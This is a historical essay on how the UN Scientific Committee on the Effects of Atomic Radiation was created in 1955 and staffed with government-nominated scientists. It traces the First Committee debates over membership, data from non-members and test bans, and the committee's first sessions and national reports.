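# How UNSCEAR's government-chosen scientists reached agreed findings across the Cold War blocs

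## Nuclear fallout, the Cold War blocs and what UNSCEAR was asked to do

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) collects and evaluates evidence on how much radiation people receive and what harm it does to them. The UN General Assembly created it on 3 December 1955, during a public dispute over nuclear weapons tests. It had fifteen member states, and each government chose its own scientists. The members included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only countries that had exploded nuclear weapons by then. The UN General Assembly's *Effects of Atomic Radiation* (1958) records that the committee delivered its first full report in June 1958 and that its members had adopted it unanimously. The committee now has 31 member states.

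The UN General Assembly founded UNSCEAR on 3 December 1955, according to the voting record for the founding resolution, *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955). The committee held its first session on 14–23 March 1956, according to *UNSCEAR*, a short history from the International Atomic Energy Agency. One historian's summary of these events misdates the founding to 3 December 1956.

### The Bikini test

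On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was far stronger than the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls to the east and on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was fishing outside the zone the United States had closed to shipping. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Inspectors found contaminated tuna in Japanese markets, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

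Fallout is the radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion. Some of it lands within hours, near or downwind of the site, and this is what hit the fishermen. But a bomb of the Bikini type also throws debris into the stratosphere, where it can stay for months or years before it comes down over much of the globe. So people in countries that had no bombs and no say in the tests were receiving some of the radiation. In April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill" on testing. A year later Britain's Medical Research Council and the National Academy of Sciences in the United States each began a review of the evidence. Both reviews came from countries that tested bombs, so they could hardly settle the matter for governments that distrusted those countries.

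### Dose, strontium-90 and the threshold

Dose is the energy that radiation deposits in a given mass of tissue. Scientists in the 1950s measured it in rads (100 rads make one gray, the present unit). Several hundred rads to the whole body within a short time can kill. People living far from the test sites could expect only a small fraction of one rad from fallout, spread over years, which is less than they received from rocks, cosmic rays and other natural sources.

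An average of this kind hides differences between substances and between people. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years and chemically resembles calcium. It passes from soil to grass to cows, and through their milk into human bone, where it keeps irradiating the bone and marrow from inside. Growing children take up the most strontium-90.

Radiation can cause two kinds of harm. Somatic effects, such as leukaemia, appear in the exposed person. Genetic effects come from damage to the reproductive cells and appear in descendants, perhaps several generations later. Australia's delegate told the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all member states discuss political and security questions, that there was apparently no cause for alarm so far, but that a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects.

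A great deal turned on whether a threshold exists, meaning a dose below which an effect does not occur. Suppose that there is none and that risk rises in proportion to dose. The expected number of cases is then

cases = risk per rad × average dose × number of people exposed.

In an invented example, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per rad, the average dose is 0.01 rad and the world population is 2.7 billion. Each person's added risk is one in a million, which most people would ignore, but the formula gives 2,700 cases. If the effect has a threshold at 1 rad and nobody's dose reaches it, there are no cases.

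The arithmetic partly explains why the argument was so hard to settle. A defender of testing could cite the one in a million and an opponent the 2,700, and both would be right. Nobody could count the victims, because a few thousand extra cases of a disease would be undetectable among the millions that occur anyway. Most geneticists had accepted since the fruit-fly experiments of the 1920s that there was no safe dose for genetic damage, but it was still unsettled whether the same was true for leukaemia and other somatic effects.

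### How each bloc stood on tests in 1955

The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, argued at the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955) that states should keep working towards a ban on atomic and hydrogen weapons and, as a first step, a ban on testing them. The Soviet Union was still testing its own weapons, and had exploded a large thermonuclear bomb on 22 November 1955, eleven days before he spoke.

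The United States and Britain held that tests with proper safeguards posed no threat to human health, though they did not deny that radiation was dangerous. James Wadsworth, for the United States, said that scientists had long recognised potential hazards and that the world needed wider knowledge of them to benefit from peaceful atomic energy. Sir Pierson Dixon, for Britain, told the UN General Assembly that recent discoveries had caused deep-rooted anxiety in a field particularly vulnerable to speculation, and that the United Nations should therefore establish the facts. Both governments wanted the facts established partly to calm alarm. The Soviet delegation thought the danger was already clear enough to act on.

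India, which belonged to neither bloc, asked the Assembly to debate the effects of radiation. On 1 December 1955 it also proposed that the states concerned start negotiations to suspend test explosions. According to the United Nations annual report for 1955–56, the First Committee rejected this second proposal and adopted a disarmament text by Canada, France, Britain and the United States, which only suggested taking account of India's idea. The Assembly passed that text on 16 December by 56 votes to 7, as resolution 914 (X). Resolution 913 (X) created UNSCEAR. The Assembly had in effect assigned the tests to the disarmament negotiators and the effects of radiation to a new committee of scientists.

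Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva in August 1955 at a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which gave some reason to think that such a committee could work. The United Nations counted 1,428 delegates from 73 states and reported that much data previously restricted for security reasons became public there.

### Resolution 913 (X), clause by clause

The preamble refers to "problems relating to the effects of ionizing radiation upon man and his environment". Ionizing radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which is how it damages living cells. V. K. Krishna Menon, the Indian delegate, told the UN General Assembly that the preamble's wording had come out of long conversations and that everyone concerned was happy with it. The wording is broad enough to cover medical X-rays and natural radiation as well as fallout, so that the committee could compare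 the radiation from bombs with all the other radiation that people receive.

Paragraph 1 establishes the committee, names its fifteen member states and asks each government to designate one scientist as its representative, with alternates and consultants. Paragraph 2 contains the tasks, which later sections call the terms of reference:

- (a) to receive and assemble "in an appropriate and useful form" the information that states furnish, namely reports on measured levels of radiation in the environment and reports on scientific work about its effects;
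- (b) to recommend uniform procedures for collecting samples, for instruments and for counting radiation;
- (c) to compile the reports on levels into one integrated account;
- (d) to review and collate the national reports on effects, and to evaluate how useful each one is;
- (e) to make yearly progress reports and to produce by 1 July 1958, or sooner if the facts allow, a summary of what is known about levels and effects, with "indications of research projects which might require further study";
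- (f) to send its documents and evaluations to the Secretary-General for publication and distribution to states.

Under the remaining paragraphs, the Secretary-General is to provide staff, UN agencies such as the World Health Organization are to co-ordinate their own work with the committee's, and "all concerned" are to make their data available. An earlier draft had asked for yearly reports only "if appropriate". The sponsors made annual reporting a duty by striking out those words, a change one delegate gratefully noted in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly.

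The UN's list of its bodies for 1955 summed up the committee's task in four verbs: receive, assemble, evaluate and disseminate. Only "evaluate" calls for much scientific judgement, and the committee was to evaluate material from governments. It got no laboratory or measuring stations. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines had suggested a UN monitoring service to fill gaps in the global data, but he did not press the idea, for the sake of harmony. He also asked whether the nuclear powers might invite the committee to watch their tests, on a reciprocal basis. The resolution included neither idea.

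The resolution also gives the committee no power to set safety standards. The uniform procedures in clause (b) concern measurement, so that a reading from Tokyo would be comparable with one from Stockholm. Recommending limits on how much radiation a person may receive was the work of an older, non-governmental body, the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

The resolution did not instruct the committee to recommend policy. Kuznetsov made this the first of the "serious weaknesses" he listed before the UN General Assembly, objecting that the Assembly was taking no stand on many countries' request for an end to nuclear tests. He also regretted that the committee would not study protection against radiation or the treatment of radiation sickness. The Soviet Union still supported the resolution. The text neither asked the committee to comment on tests nor forbade it to, and in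 June 1958 the members argued over whether to do so.

The resolution also left a gap in where information could come from. Clause (a) covers only reports from members of the United Nations or its specialized agencies, which excluded East Germany and the People's Republic of China, whose seat the government on Taiwan held. India moved to delete the restriction, arguing that radiation affects people whether or not their government has a seat, and the Soviet Union agreed. The United States replied that the change would reopen political issues that the Assembly had already decided. The amendment lost by 28 votes to 21 with 8 abstentions, and a companion amendment on the distribution of documents in clause (f) lost by 30 to 22 with 7 abstentions. The Assembly adopted the whole resolution without a vote minutes later, but these two fairly close votes qualify any claim that the committee had unanimous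 support when it was founded.

### The fifteen members

The sponsors' draft provided for eleven members, and an amendment by twenty delegations raised the number to fifteen. The table groups the fifteen by their formal military alliances at the end of 1955.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western allies | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, France, Belgium, Australia |
| Soviet bloc | Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia |
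| Others | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Japan, India, Egypt, Sweden |

The groupings in the top two rows are fairly secure. The first five Western states belonged to NATO and Australia had its own defence pact with the United States, while the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia were both in the Warsaw Pact. The bottom row is more debatable. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had signed the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so one could well count them as Western. Japan also had a security treaty with the United States and hosted American forces, but it had been harmed by fallout, and its public strongly opposed the tests. It was not yet a member of the United Nations, whose roster for the end of 1955 does not list it. Sweden was neutral and India non-aligned. Egypt was also outside the alliances, but it had just agreed to buy arms from Czechoslovakia, and some in the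 West saw it as leaning east.

The West had six of the fifteen seats, or as many as ten if Japan and the Latin American members are counted with it. The Soviet bloc had two, held by the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. On the narrower count, the Western allies needed two of the seven other members to form a majority of eight, while the Soviet bloc needed six.

### Three ways to fill a scientific body

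Governments chose the scientists who sat on UNSCEAR, and the American delegation insisted on this rule of state nomination. Wadsworth told the UN General Assembly that the scientists would represent their states and would not serve "in their personal capacities". Accordingly, the UN roster lists fifteen countries for the committee and names no scientists. A government unhappy with its representative could send another.

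Members who serve in a personal capacity, by contrast, are appointed by someone other than their own government and answer only for their own judgement. The International Commission on Radiological Protection chose its own members this way, for their expertise and not their nationality. The United Nations also had such bodies, including its budget advisory committee, whose nine members the General Assembly appointed by name, in their "individual capacities", normally for three years. Nationality can still play a part, however, so the practical difference from state nomination can be smaller than the legal one. When the American member's term ended in 1955, the United Nations recorded another American as his replacement, and a Soviet citizen sat on the same committee.

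Experts can also write a report that governments then approve. The best-known case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, established in 1988. Governments and other organisations nominate candidates, the panel's scientific leadership selects the authors, and the authors draft the assessment. Government delegates then review the summary for policymakers line by line, and the panel publishes it only once they agree on it.

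Under Resolution 913 (X), the scientists on UNSCEAR were to adopt their own report, and the Assembly would receive it as a finished document. A government that wanted to influence the wording had to do so earlier, through its choice of scientist and any instructions it gave him.

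## 1955: why the United Nations appointed countries and not individual scientists

The first draft of the resolution gave the seats to states, and nobody who spoke in the First Committee on 2 or 4 November 1955 tried to change that. Eight states sponsored the draft, including Australia and the United States, which introduced it. The draft named eleven countries and asked each government to send "one scientist". The delegates argued about which countries should have a seat, how many scientists each could send and what the new scientific committee could do. Most found state nomination convenient, but for different reasons.

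Seven of the eleven countries already had a scientist on the committee that advised the Secretary-General on the Geneva conference of August 1955. According to the United Nations roster, these were Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, India, the Soviet Union and the United States. Brazil's delegate said that his country was automatically on the new list for this reason. So the sponsors seem to have started with this group and added Australia, Czechoslovakia, Japan and Sweden.

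The debate took only a few days. V. K. Krishna Menon of India went through his amendments one by one on 2 November (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 777th Meeting*, 1955), and most of the replies came two days later (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 780th Meeting*, 1955). The UN General Assembly recorded that the First Committee unanimously adopted an amended draft on 7 November, at its 782nd meeting. The table shows what became of the main proposals.

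| Proposal | Proposed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Scientists" in place of "one scientist" | India | One representative per country, with alternates and consultants |
| Seats for Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico | Twenty Latin American states | Accepted |
| Seats for the People's Republic of China and Romania | Soviet Union | Neither got a seat |
| Information from any source, not only from members of the UN or its agencies | India, Soviet Union | Lost in the First Committee and again in the plenary |
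| Collective evaluation of the reports received | India | Left out |
| An amendment on test explosions | Indonesia and Syria | Lost by 36 to 16, with 7 abstentions |
| Work on protection and on treating radiation sickness | Soviet Union | Left out |
| Yearly reports as a duty | India | Accepted |

### One scientist or several

Menon wanted the draft to use the plural "scientists". He argued that one person could not do the work alone and would have to find his own colleagues, so his government would in effect have handed him its power to appoint. Menon told the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that delegations to international conferences did not work like this. He thought the sponsors agreed with him and had just worded the draft badly.

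The original wording, read literally, let each scientist choose his own helpers. India's amendment would therefore have given governments more control over the committee.

Sir Pierson Dixon, for Britain, objected that several scientists from each country could make the committee unwieldy. He preferred Canada's suggestion that each country send one scientist, who could call on alternates and consultants. He said the scientists they hoped to attract would probably have heavy commitments at home and need people to stand in for them. The resolution followed the Canadian suggestion. India got most of what it had asked for, because governments could send a team, and Britain kept the rule of one representative per country.

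The two delegations also differed over the committee's name. Menon preferred the Americans' original term, "special technical committee". Britain had introduced the word "scientific" at an earlier meeting, and Dixon argued that it would help recruit eminent scientists, who would want an assurance that the work was essentially scientific. Menon accepted the name, but said he assumed that the committee would not be an academic body promoting science for its own sake.

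### What a country could contribute

Brazil's delegate argued that a committee of countries could draw on all the resources of each, whereas a committee of persons would have only what each individual, "however outstanding", could contribute. This mattered because UNSCEAR would have no laboratory or measuring stations of its own.

American records from the same months give an idea of the resources he meant. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency that built and tested nuclear weapons, also paid for much of the country's research on radiation and health. Its *Minutes, Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1955) record that Congress had given the commission's biology and medicine division $27 million for the current year. The division's Sunshine programme measured strontium-90 in soil and in human bone. The minutes also mention more than forty reports from recent weapons tests that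 dealt with civilian medical and biological subjects and were still classified.

A scientist chosen by the United Nations for personal distinction could not have released any of those reports, while a representative of the United States government could at least contact the people who could. Nobody put it this way in the First Committee, but this is probably the strongest version of Brazil's case.

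A government that owned the data could still withhold it, whoever sat on the committee, and the resolution only called on "all concerned" to make their data available. The American advisers themselves thought too much was kept secret. In September they unanimously recommended that the agency separate out whatever it could declassify and make it public.

### The dispute over travel expenses

The United States explained its view most fully in an argument over who should pay the scientists' expenses. The General Assembly's budget committee, the Fifth Committee, had agreed that the United Nations would pay their travel and daily allowances, at an estimated cost of $43,000 for all fifteen, although its expert advisers had recommended that governments pay. On 3 December James Wadsworth, for the United States, told the Assembly that UN payments would confuse the scientists' status. He said people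 might think they were advising the Secretary-General or serving in a personal capacity, when UNSCEAR was to be a "governmental body".

Dixon agreed, calling the payments an unnecessary misuse of UN funds because the members would represent their governments. Both delegations asked the Fifth Committee to reverse its decision at the second reading of the budget. The sum was tiny for either government, so the principle must have mattered more than the saving, at least to the Americans.

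Wadsworth did not say why the principle mattered so much, but one likely reason is that it let each state choose its own scientist. If the General Assembly had appointed individual experts by name, a majority of other states could in principle have chosen among American candidates or passed over all of them. Under state nomination, no other state had a say in which American sat on UNSCEAR. The rule gave the same protection to the Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most votes in the Assembly. This is an inference from the rules, but it fits the Soviet delegation's behaviour. Vasily Kuznetsov criticised the resolution at length on 3 December but did not list state nomination among its weaknesses.

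Menon did not object to it either. "We are appointing a committee of countries", he told the UN General Assembly the same day, and he trusted that the countries would send their leading scientists. He argued that the Assembly therefore had no need to restrict the information such an eminent and responsible committee could look at. The Americans did not like this conclusion.

### Eleven seats or fifteen

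The United States and Britain wanted a small committee. Wadsworth said that more than eleven members would be unwieldy, and that scientific effectiveness had to come first in a body that would not deal with economic, political or social questions. Dixon told the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that the main thing was to find the scientists with the greatest experience, and that geographical distribution should not be the dominant consideration "in so exceptional a case". He thought the list of eleven took due account of geography anyway.

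Argentina had complained that the list contained no Spanish-speaking country. Dixon replied that adding members would hardly solve the problem. The Danish delegate had said that Sweden's representative might call on scientists from the other Scandinavian countries, and Dixon suggested that the Latin Americans could perhaps do something similar. This apparently meant that Brazil would bring in Spanish-speaking colleagues.

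The argument for a small expert body did not fit well with a draft that gave the seats to countries. Nobody had chosen the eleven states by ranking the world's radiation scientists. Once countries held the seats, any country with competent scientists could reasonably ask why it had been left out.

Speaking for the Latin American states, Ecuador's delegate proposed adding Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico, whose scientists, he said, were fully up to the standard of the original eleven. The draft gave four seats to the "Anglo-Saxon countries" (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) and one to all of Latin America. He said the Assembly should consider geography and language as well as science, and "above all" democracy. Brazil also sponsored the amendment, although it already had a seat.

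Menon had already proposed Egypt and Mexico, and he also argued that the Assembly should avoid creating an "oligarchy" in atomic energy. He thought that countries "not committed in that field" might be the best qualified if the aim was to examine the facts in a strictly scientific spirit, though he did not wish to suggest that American or Soviet scientists would lack objectivity. The meaning of "committed" is not quite clear, but he presumably had weapons in mind, since India had a civilian atomic programme of its own. He did not propose leaving out the nuclear powers, without which the committee would have lacked most of the data on fallout.

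Wadsworth said that the United States deeply regretted having to oppose the Latin American states. It had settled on eleven countries before it saw their amendment, and meant no criticism of the countries they proposed. But the amendment's sponsors made up a third of the UN's sixty members at the time, and the First Committee accepted all four additions.

The enlargement did the Western powers little harm. Five of the original eleven members belonged to Western alliances in the narrow sense used in the previous section, so they needed one more vote for a majority of six. With fifteen members they needed two. If Japan and the Latin American states count as Western, the West's share rose slightly, from seven seats in eleven to ten in fifteen. The Soviet bloc still had two seats. These figures assume that the committee would decide by majority vote, and the delegates in New York did not discuss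 whether it would.

### The People's Republic of China and data from non-members

Kuznetsov proposed two other members, the People's Republic of China and Romania. He told the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that radiation did not stop at frontiers, so scientists from all countries should study it. He argued that without the People's Republic, the scientific committee would lose the experience of Chinese scientists and all information about a vast area of the world. He added that Romanian scientists had done considerable work in the field.

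The scientific argument for including China was good. The United Nations listed China's population as about 463 million, the largest of any member. But the government on Taiwan held China's seat, and its representative, Tingfu Tsiang, could not supply measurements from the mainland. The proposal would also have served Soviet interests. It would have raised the Soviet bloc from two seats in eleven to four in thirteen, and given the government in Beijing a place in a UN body while the Assembly was refusing it one.

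Dixon said only that the proposal would raise "highly controversial questions out of keeping with the subject". A country did not have to belong to the United Nations to be included, since the sponsors had named Japan, which was not yet a member, and had written a special paragraph to invite it. Romania was also not a member in November and joined on 14 December. China was a difficult case because two governments claimed to speak for it, and the majority did not want to reopen that dispute over a scientific committee. Neither of the Soviet candidates got a seat, and the People's Republic joined UNSCEAR only decades later.

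India opposed the restriction on who could supply information and tried to separate that question from the question of seats. Menon told the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that it did not matter whether the source of a document was properly called a state, a "territory" or a "country". Two days later he compared radiation with weather and epidemics, subjects on which he said nobody would refuse information for political reasons. He said his amendment would not admit any new members or conflict with any decision the Assembly had taken that year.

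Wadsworth had said that political considerations should stay out of the debate. Menon answered that the restriction had brought them in. Dixon argued that because this was to be a United Nations inquiry, the committee had to respect the organisation's decisions about who represented whom. He was probably right that Menon's amendment had a political side, since it would have let a UN body deal with authorities that most members did not recognise. But Menon's practical point was also sound, because a world survey of fallout would have a large gap without mainland China.

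The First Committee rejected the change. Menon proposed it again in the plenary on 3 December and lost by the fairly narrow margins given in the previous section.

### Bomb radiation and other radiation

The Soviet delegation wanted the resolution to treat radiation from bombs separately from radiation in general. Sir Percy Spender, the Australian delegate, had used figures to argue the opposite, according to the UN General Assembly. His figures were in roentgens, an older unit of exposure roughly equal to a rad for this purpose. He said a person at sea level received about 1.5 roentgens over thirty years from cosmic rays, 0 to 3 from soil and rocks, and about 1 from potassium in the body. Medical X-rays might add 0.5 in a country with good health services. He said reactors and atomic weapons had so far increased the total only slightly.

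Menon thought this missed the point. He said people had adapted to the normal level of radiation, as they had to the normal temperature, and a change in either could be disastrous. He added that there was no threshold for mutations.

Dixon saw no reason to separate bombs from peaceful uses, since a mutation caused by a reactor was as serious as one caused by fallout. Kuznetsov replied that people could control radiation from peaceful uses but not from explosions, and said the two were as unlike as a hurricane and a fan. These arguments did not really contradict each other, because Kuznetsov was talking about which source governments should stop, while Dixon was talking about what a given dose does to the body. Dixon's approach was the more natural one for a committee studying biological effects, and it also suited a government that was testing bombs. The resolution refers to ionizing radiation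 without singling out bombs.

Poland and the Soviet Union also asked for work on protection and on the treatment of radiation sickness. Poland's delegate said that Polish research had led to a daily exposure limit of 0.01 roentgen for X-rays and gamma rays, lower than the generally accepted one, and he wanted uniform standards of protection. Dixon said that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office were already dealing with the matter. Kuznetsov reasonably replied that two other international bodies were already studying radiation itself, so if overlap was an objection, it applied to the whole committee. The sponsors still left protection out.

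### The vote on test explosions

Kuznetsov pressed in the First Committee, and later in the plenary, for the Assembly to take a position on ending tests. The Americans said that a clause on prohibiting weapons belonged in the Disarmament Commission. Kuznetsov rejected this because explosions were the main source of the radiation under discussion. Brazil sided with the Americans and regretted that some delegations were dragging disarmament into a technical debate.

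Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment of their own. Menon said that India had not proposed discontinuing test explosions in this debate, but was bound to support the amendment because it matched India's long-held position. Dixon said that Britain would vote against it because military matters were out of place. The First Committee rejected the amendment in a roll-call vote by 36 to 16, with 7 abstentions. These are the General Assembly's corrected figures, since the first count wrongly listed Costa Rica as a supporter when it had abstained.

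Fifty-nine of the sixty members took part. The later plenary vote on data from non-members split differently, with 21 states in favour and 28 against. Some governments that would not support the amendment on tests were apparently willing to let the committee receive data from anywhere. If so, some states that voted with the United States and Britain on weapons did not share their view of what the committee should be.

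### Collective evaluation

India also wanted the committee to evaluate collectively the reports it received, which would have required the members to reach a common judgement on the evidence. Dixon opposed this. He said experience had already shown how extraordinarily difficult it was to get a consensus "even among the geneticists of a single country". In his view, the first task was to gather the facts, and the committee could evaluate the usefulness of the various reports on strictly scientific grounds.

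His doubts were reasonable. In 1955 geneticists could measure mutation rates in flies and mice, but had to guess how far the results applied to people. If British geneticists could not agree on this, a committee that included Soviet, American and Japanese scientists was unlikely to do better. A failed attempt at consensus might also have done more public harm than a plain collection of data.

The resolution gave the committee the narrower job of judging how useful each national report was, but it also called for a summary by July 1958. Dixon's distinction is hard to maintain in a summary, because fifteen scientists cannot summarise what is known about leukaemia or mutations without deciding which results they believe. The committee would therefore have to attempt something close to a collective evaluation.

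### What each government gained

The United States got most of what it wanted. The committee was a governmental body with limited tasks. It had no instruction to comment on tests and could not receive data from governments that Washington did not recognise. In return, the Americans accepted fifteen members instead of eleven and a duty to report every year, and agreed that scientists from the Soviet Union, India and Japan would help write the UN's account of fallout.

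American officials were pleased with the outcome. On 1 December, the Atomic Energy Commission's medical advisers heard about a letter from the American delegation at the United Nations to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. According to the commission's *Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1955), the delegation praised a specialist whom the commission had sent to New York to help, and credited him with making the UN committee's charter "more reasonable in scope and sound in technical content". This is a second-hand report of a thank-you letter, and the details of his changes are missing, but it is good evidence that the agency in charge of American tests helped define what the committee would study. Some historians go further and argue that the whole design was meant to contain the issue of tests, a claim examined in a later section.

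The Soviet Union lost on almost every amendment it proposed or supported, failing to get a statement on tests, a seat for Beijing, work on protection or access to data from non-members. Kuznetsov nevertheless told the UN General Assembly that the resolution would have a useful influence on international co-operation, and that UN bodies could take up the Soviet proposals later. The Soviet Union had a seat for itself and one for Czechoslovakia. If it had refused them, it would have left the other thirteen members to decide how dangerous fallout was. As a member, it could argue the point in the committee and object to conclusions it disliked.

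Western governments had reasons to want the Soviet Union to take part. They could already work with one another on the science. The Atomic Energy Commission's September minutes mention a genetics conference planned for later that month at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. Britain, Canada and the United States were to attend, perhaps with Sweden and Norway, and one aim was to divide the research between countries. A group of allies could produce good genetics, but it could not reassure a public that suspected the testing powers of playing down the danger. A report that Soviet and Indian scientists had also accepted would have a better chance of doing so.

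The Geneva conference had probably made the Americans more confident that this could work. John Bugher, then head of the agency's biology and medicine division, told the advisers in September that nobody at the conference had injected political views. About half of the 1,110 papers had come from the United States. If the new committee worked mainly from scientific reports from governments, the Americans could expect to supply a large share of them.

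India obtained a seat, the yearly reports and the two additional members it had asked for. It also got a paragraph added to the end of the resolution, apparently its request that the committee receive the records of the Assembly's debate. The scientists could therefore read what the delegates had said about tests, although the Assembly had refused to instruct them to comment on the subject. The fifteen governments had a little over three months to choose their representatives before the committee first met.

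## 1956 to 1958: whom governments sent and how the committee worked

The governments mostly chose senior radiation specialists, and some of these had close ties to the agency that ran their country's atomic programme. The American representative, Shields Warren, was a Boston pathologist who had been the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission's biology and medicine division. By 1956 he was vice chairman of the outside experts who advised that division. They met in May, two months after UNSCEAR's first session, and Warren reported to them on it as the United States representative, according to minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1956). (The minutes date the session to April, but the committee's own papers give March.)

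Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, named his country's two scientists in the House of Commons on 17 April 1958. E. E. Pochin, the representative, directed the Medical Research Council's Department of Clinical Research at University College Hospital Medical School in London. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, lists his alternate, W. G. Marley, as head of the health physics division at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment.

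The table lists some of the main delegates. The dates matter because governments could replace their scientists and the committee changed its officers.

| Country | Scientist | Place on the committee | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Shields Warren | Representative, 1956 and 1958 | Pathologist, adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission |
| Britain | E. E. Pochin | Representative, April 1958 | Medical Research Council |
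| Soviet Union | Andrei Lebedinsky | Representative | Physiologist |
| Soviet Union | A. M. Kuzin | Delegate, 1958 or 1959 | Radiobiologist |
| India | V. R. Khanolkar | Representative | Pathologist, Indian Cancer Research Centre, Bombay |
| Australia | C. E. Eddy | First chairman, March 1956 | Commonwealth X-ray and Radium Laboratory |
| Brazil | Carlos Chagas | Vice-chairman, then chairman, 1956 | Institute of Biophysics, University of Brazil |
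| Belgium | Zénon Bacq | Vice-chairman from autumn 1956 | University of Liège |
| Sweden | Rolf Sievert | Chairman, 1958 or 1959 | Professor of radiation physics, Stockholm |

A photograph in the IAEA's *Bulletin* for 1959 shows some of the delegates at a table in the UN headquarters. It dates from February 1958 at the earliest, because the caption lists the Egyptian delegate under the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed that month. Sievert is in the chair, and a second Swede, the cell researcher Torbjörn Caspersson, sits further along. The resolution allowed alternates, so a country whose scientist was chairing could have someone else speak for it.

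Gioacchino Failla, an American physicist, sits two places from Sievert. He represented the International Commission on Radiological Protection and its sister commission on measurement units. In 1956 he had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's medical advisers, with Warren as his deputy. The picture therefore includes two senior advisers to the US atomic agency, only one of whom attended as an official US delegate. Failla had told the advisers in May 1956 that the most important thing was "not to undermine the authority" of the radiological protection commission, because there was always a danger that the UN committee might become a political agency.

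### Where the delegates worked

*Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, the record of a US congressional hearing, contains a longer list of delegates and their employers. Charles Dunham, head of the Atomic Energy Commission's biology and medicine division, supplied the list after the hearing's chairman asked him who sat on the UN committee and about their scientific standing. It dates from 1962, when UNSCEAR was about to publish its second full report, so it is only a rough guide to the delegations of 1956–58.

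The first four countries in alphabetical order, Argentina, Australia, Belgium and Brazil, had eleven delegates between them:

| Employer | Delegates | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy agency | 3 | All three Argentines |
| Other state laboratory | 2 | One Australian, one delegate for Belgium |
| University or university institute | 5 | One Australian, all four Brazilians |
| Not given | 1 | One delegate for Belgium |

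None of these countries had nuclear weapons, so we cannot tell from the count whether the testing powers filled the committee with their own atomic officials. It does show that governments used the same rule differently. Argentina's delegation came entirely from its National Commission of Atomic Energy, while Brazil sent four academics, one of them a Jesuit priest who directed the physics institute at the Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. Australia's first delegate ran the Commonwealth X-ray and Radium Laboratory, as Eddy had in 1956, so Australia seems to have given the seat to whoever held that post.

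J. A. Cohen, the delegate for Belgium counted in the table under state laboratories, worked in the Netherlands. His employer was a medical-biological laboratory at Rijswijk that belonged to the defence branch of TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The Netherlands had no seat on UNSCEAR. Belgium may have been sharing its seat with a neighbour, much as Denmark's delegate had suggested in 1955 that Sweden could do for Scandinavia, though this is a guess. Whatever the reason, a government could nominate a scientist who worked abroad and was not its own employee.

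The committee also came to print its delegates' names. UNSCEAR's *List of scientific experts, members of national delegations* (1964) accurately describes them as both experts and national delegates. The list alone does not show which role came first when a delegate's own view conflicted with his government's interests.

### March 1956: what to ask governments for

At the first session the members mainly discussed the scope and organisation of their work. They elected Eddy as chairman and Chagas as vice-chairman and divided the field into five subjects, according to UNSCEAR's *Premier rapport annuel du Comité scientifique pour l'étude des effets des radiations* (1956), the committee's first progress report:

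- genetics;
- the effects of radioactive substances that the body absorbs, and of radiation from outside it;
- natural background radiation;
- medical and occupational exposure;
- contamination of the environment.

Like the resolution, the list did not single out bombs. Fallout came under the last heading and, because of strontium-90, partly under the second.

The members also had to settle who could read what governments sent in. Warren told the American advisers that arranging how to receive and distribute information had been the most important part of the session, and that there was "general agreement finally" that all material should go to all countries. The word "finally" suggests that some delegates had needed persuading, though the minutes do not name them. The decision meant that Soviet and American scientists could read each other's measurements directly. If reports had gone only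 to the secretariat, they would have had to trust someone else's summary of the other bloc's data.

On 9 April the committee's secretary sent the session's conclusions to the member states of the UN and its agencies, and the committee invited them to send data. Twenty-four governments and the World Meteorological Organization submitted a total of fifty reports in time for the second session.

| Sender | Reports |
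|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 8 |
| United States | 6 |
| Japan | 4 |
| Brazil, Britain, Canada | 3 each |
| Argentina, Belgium, India, Mexico | 2 each |
| Australia, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, Sweden | 1 each |
| Nine states without a seat | 1 each |
| World Meteorological Organization | 1 |

All fifteen members had sent at least one report. The number of reports is a poor measure of how much each member contributed, because Sweden's single report had fifteen parts and France's had twelve. The number of Soviet reports is still notable, since after the Geneva conference the Americans could have expected to supply most of the evidence. The committee listed the reports in order of arrival. The first was American, and the first Soviet one came thirty-seventh, followed by seven more from the Soviet Union. One Soviet report gave preliminary data on how atomic explosions had affected radioactivity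 in the lower air and the soil. Others dealt with strontium-90 in the atmosphere, how crops took up fission products, and how these products passed through a cow.

The American papers included a bulletin from the Sunshine programme on strontium-90. Warren had also asked for data from the series of tests that the United States was conducting in the Pacific when the advisers met in May. He told Dunham that "any of the fallout data as it comes from the shots" would be helpful.

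Warren also wanted a study of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors to go to the UN as a release from the National Academy of Sciences. The study came from the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, an American-funded research body in Japan, and the Japanese had suggested publishing it there. The advisers agreed that the Academy and the Japanese should present it jointly. Warren insisted above all that it come out before anyone presented the results separately. UNSCEAR's list includes a paper on the survivors' children, presumably this one, under the United States alone.

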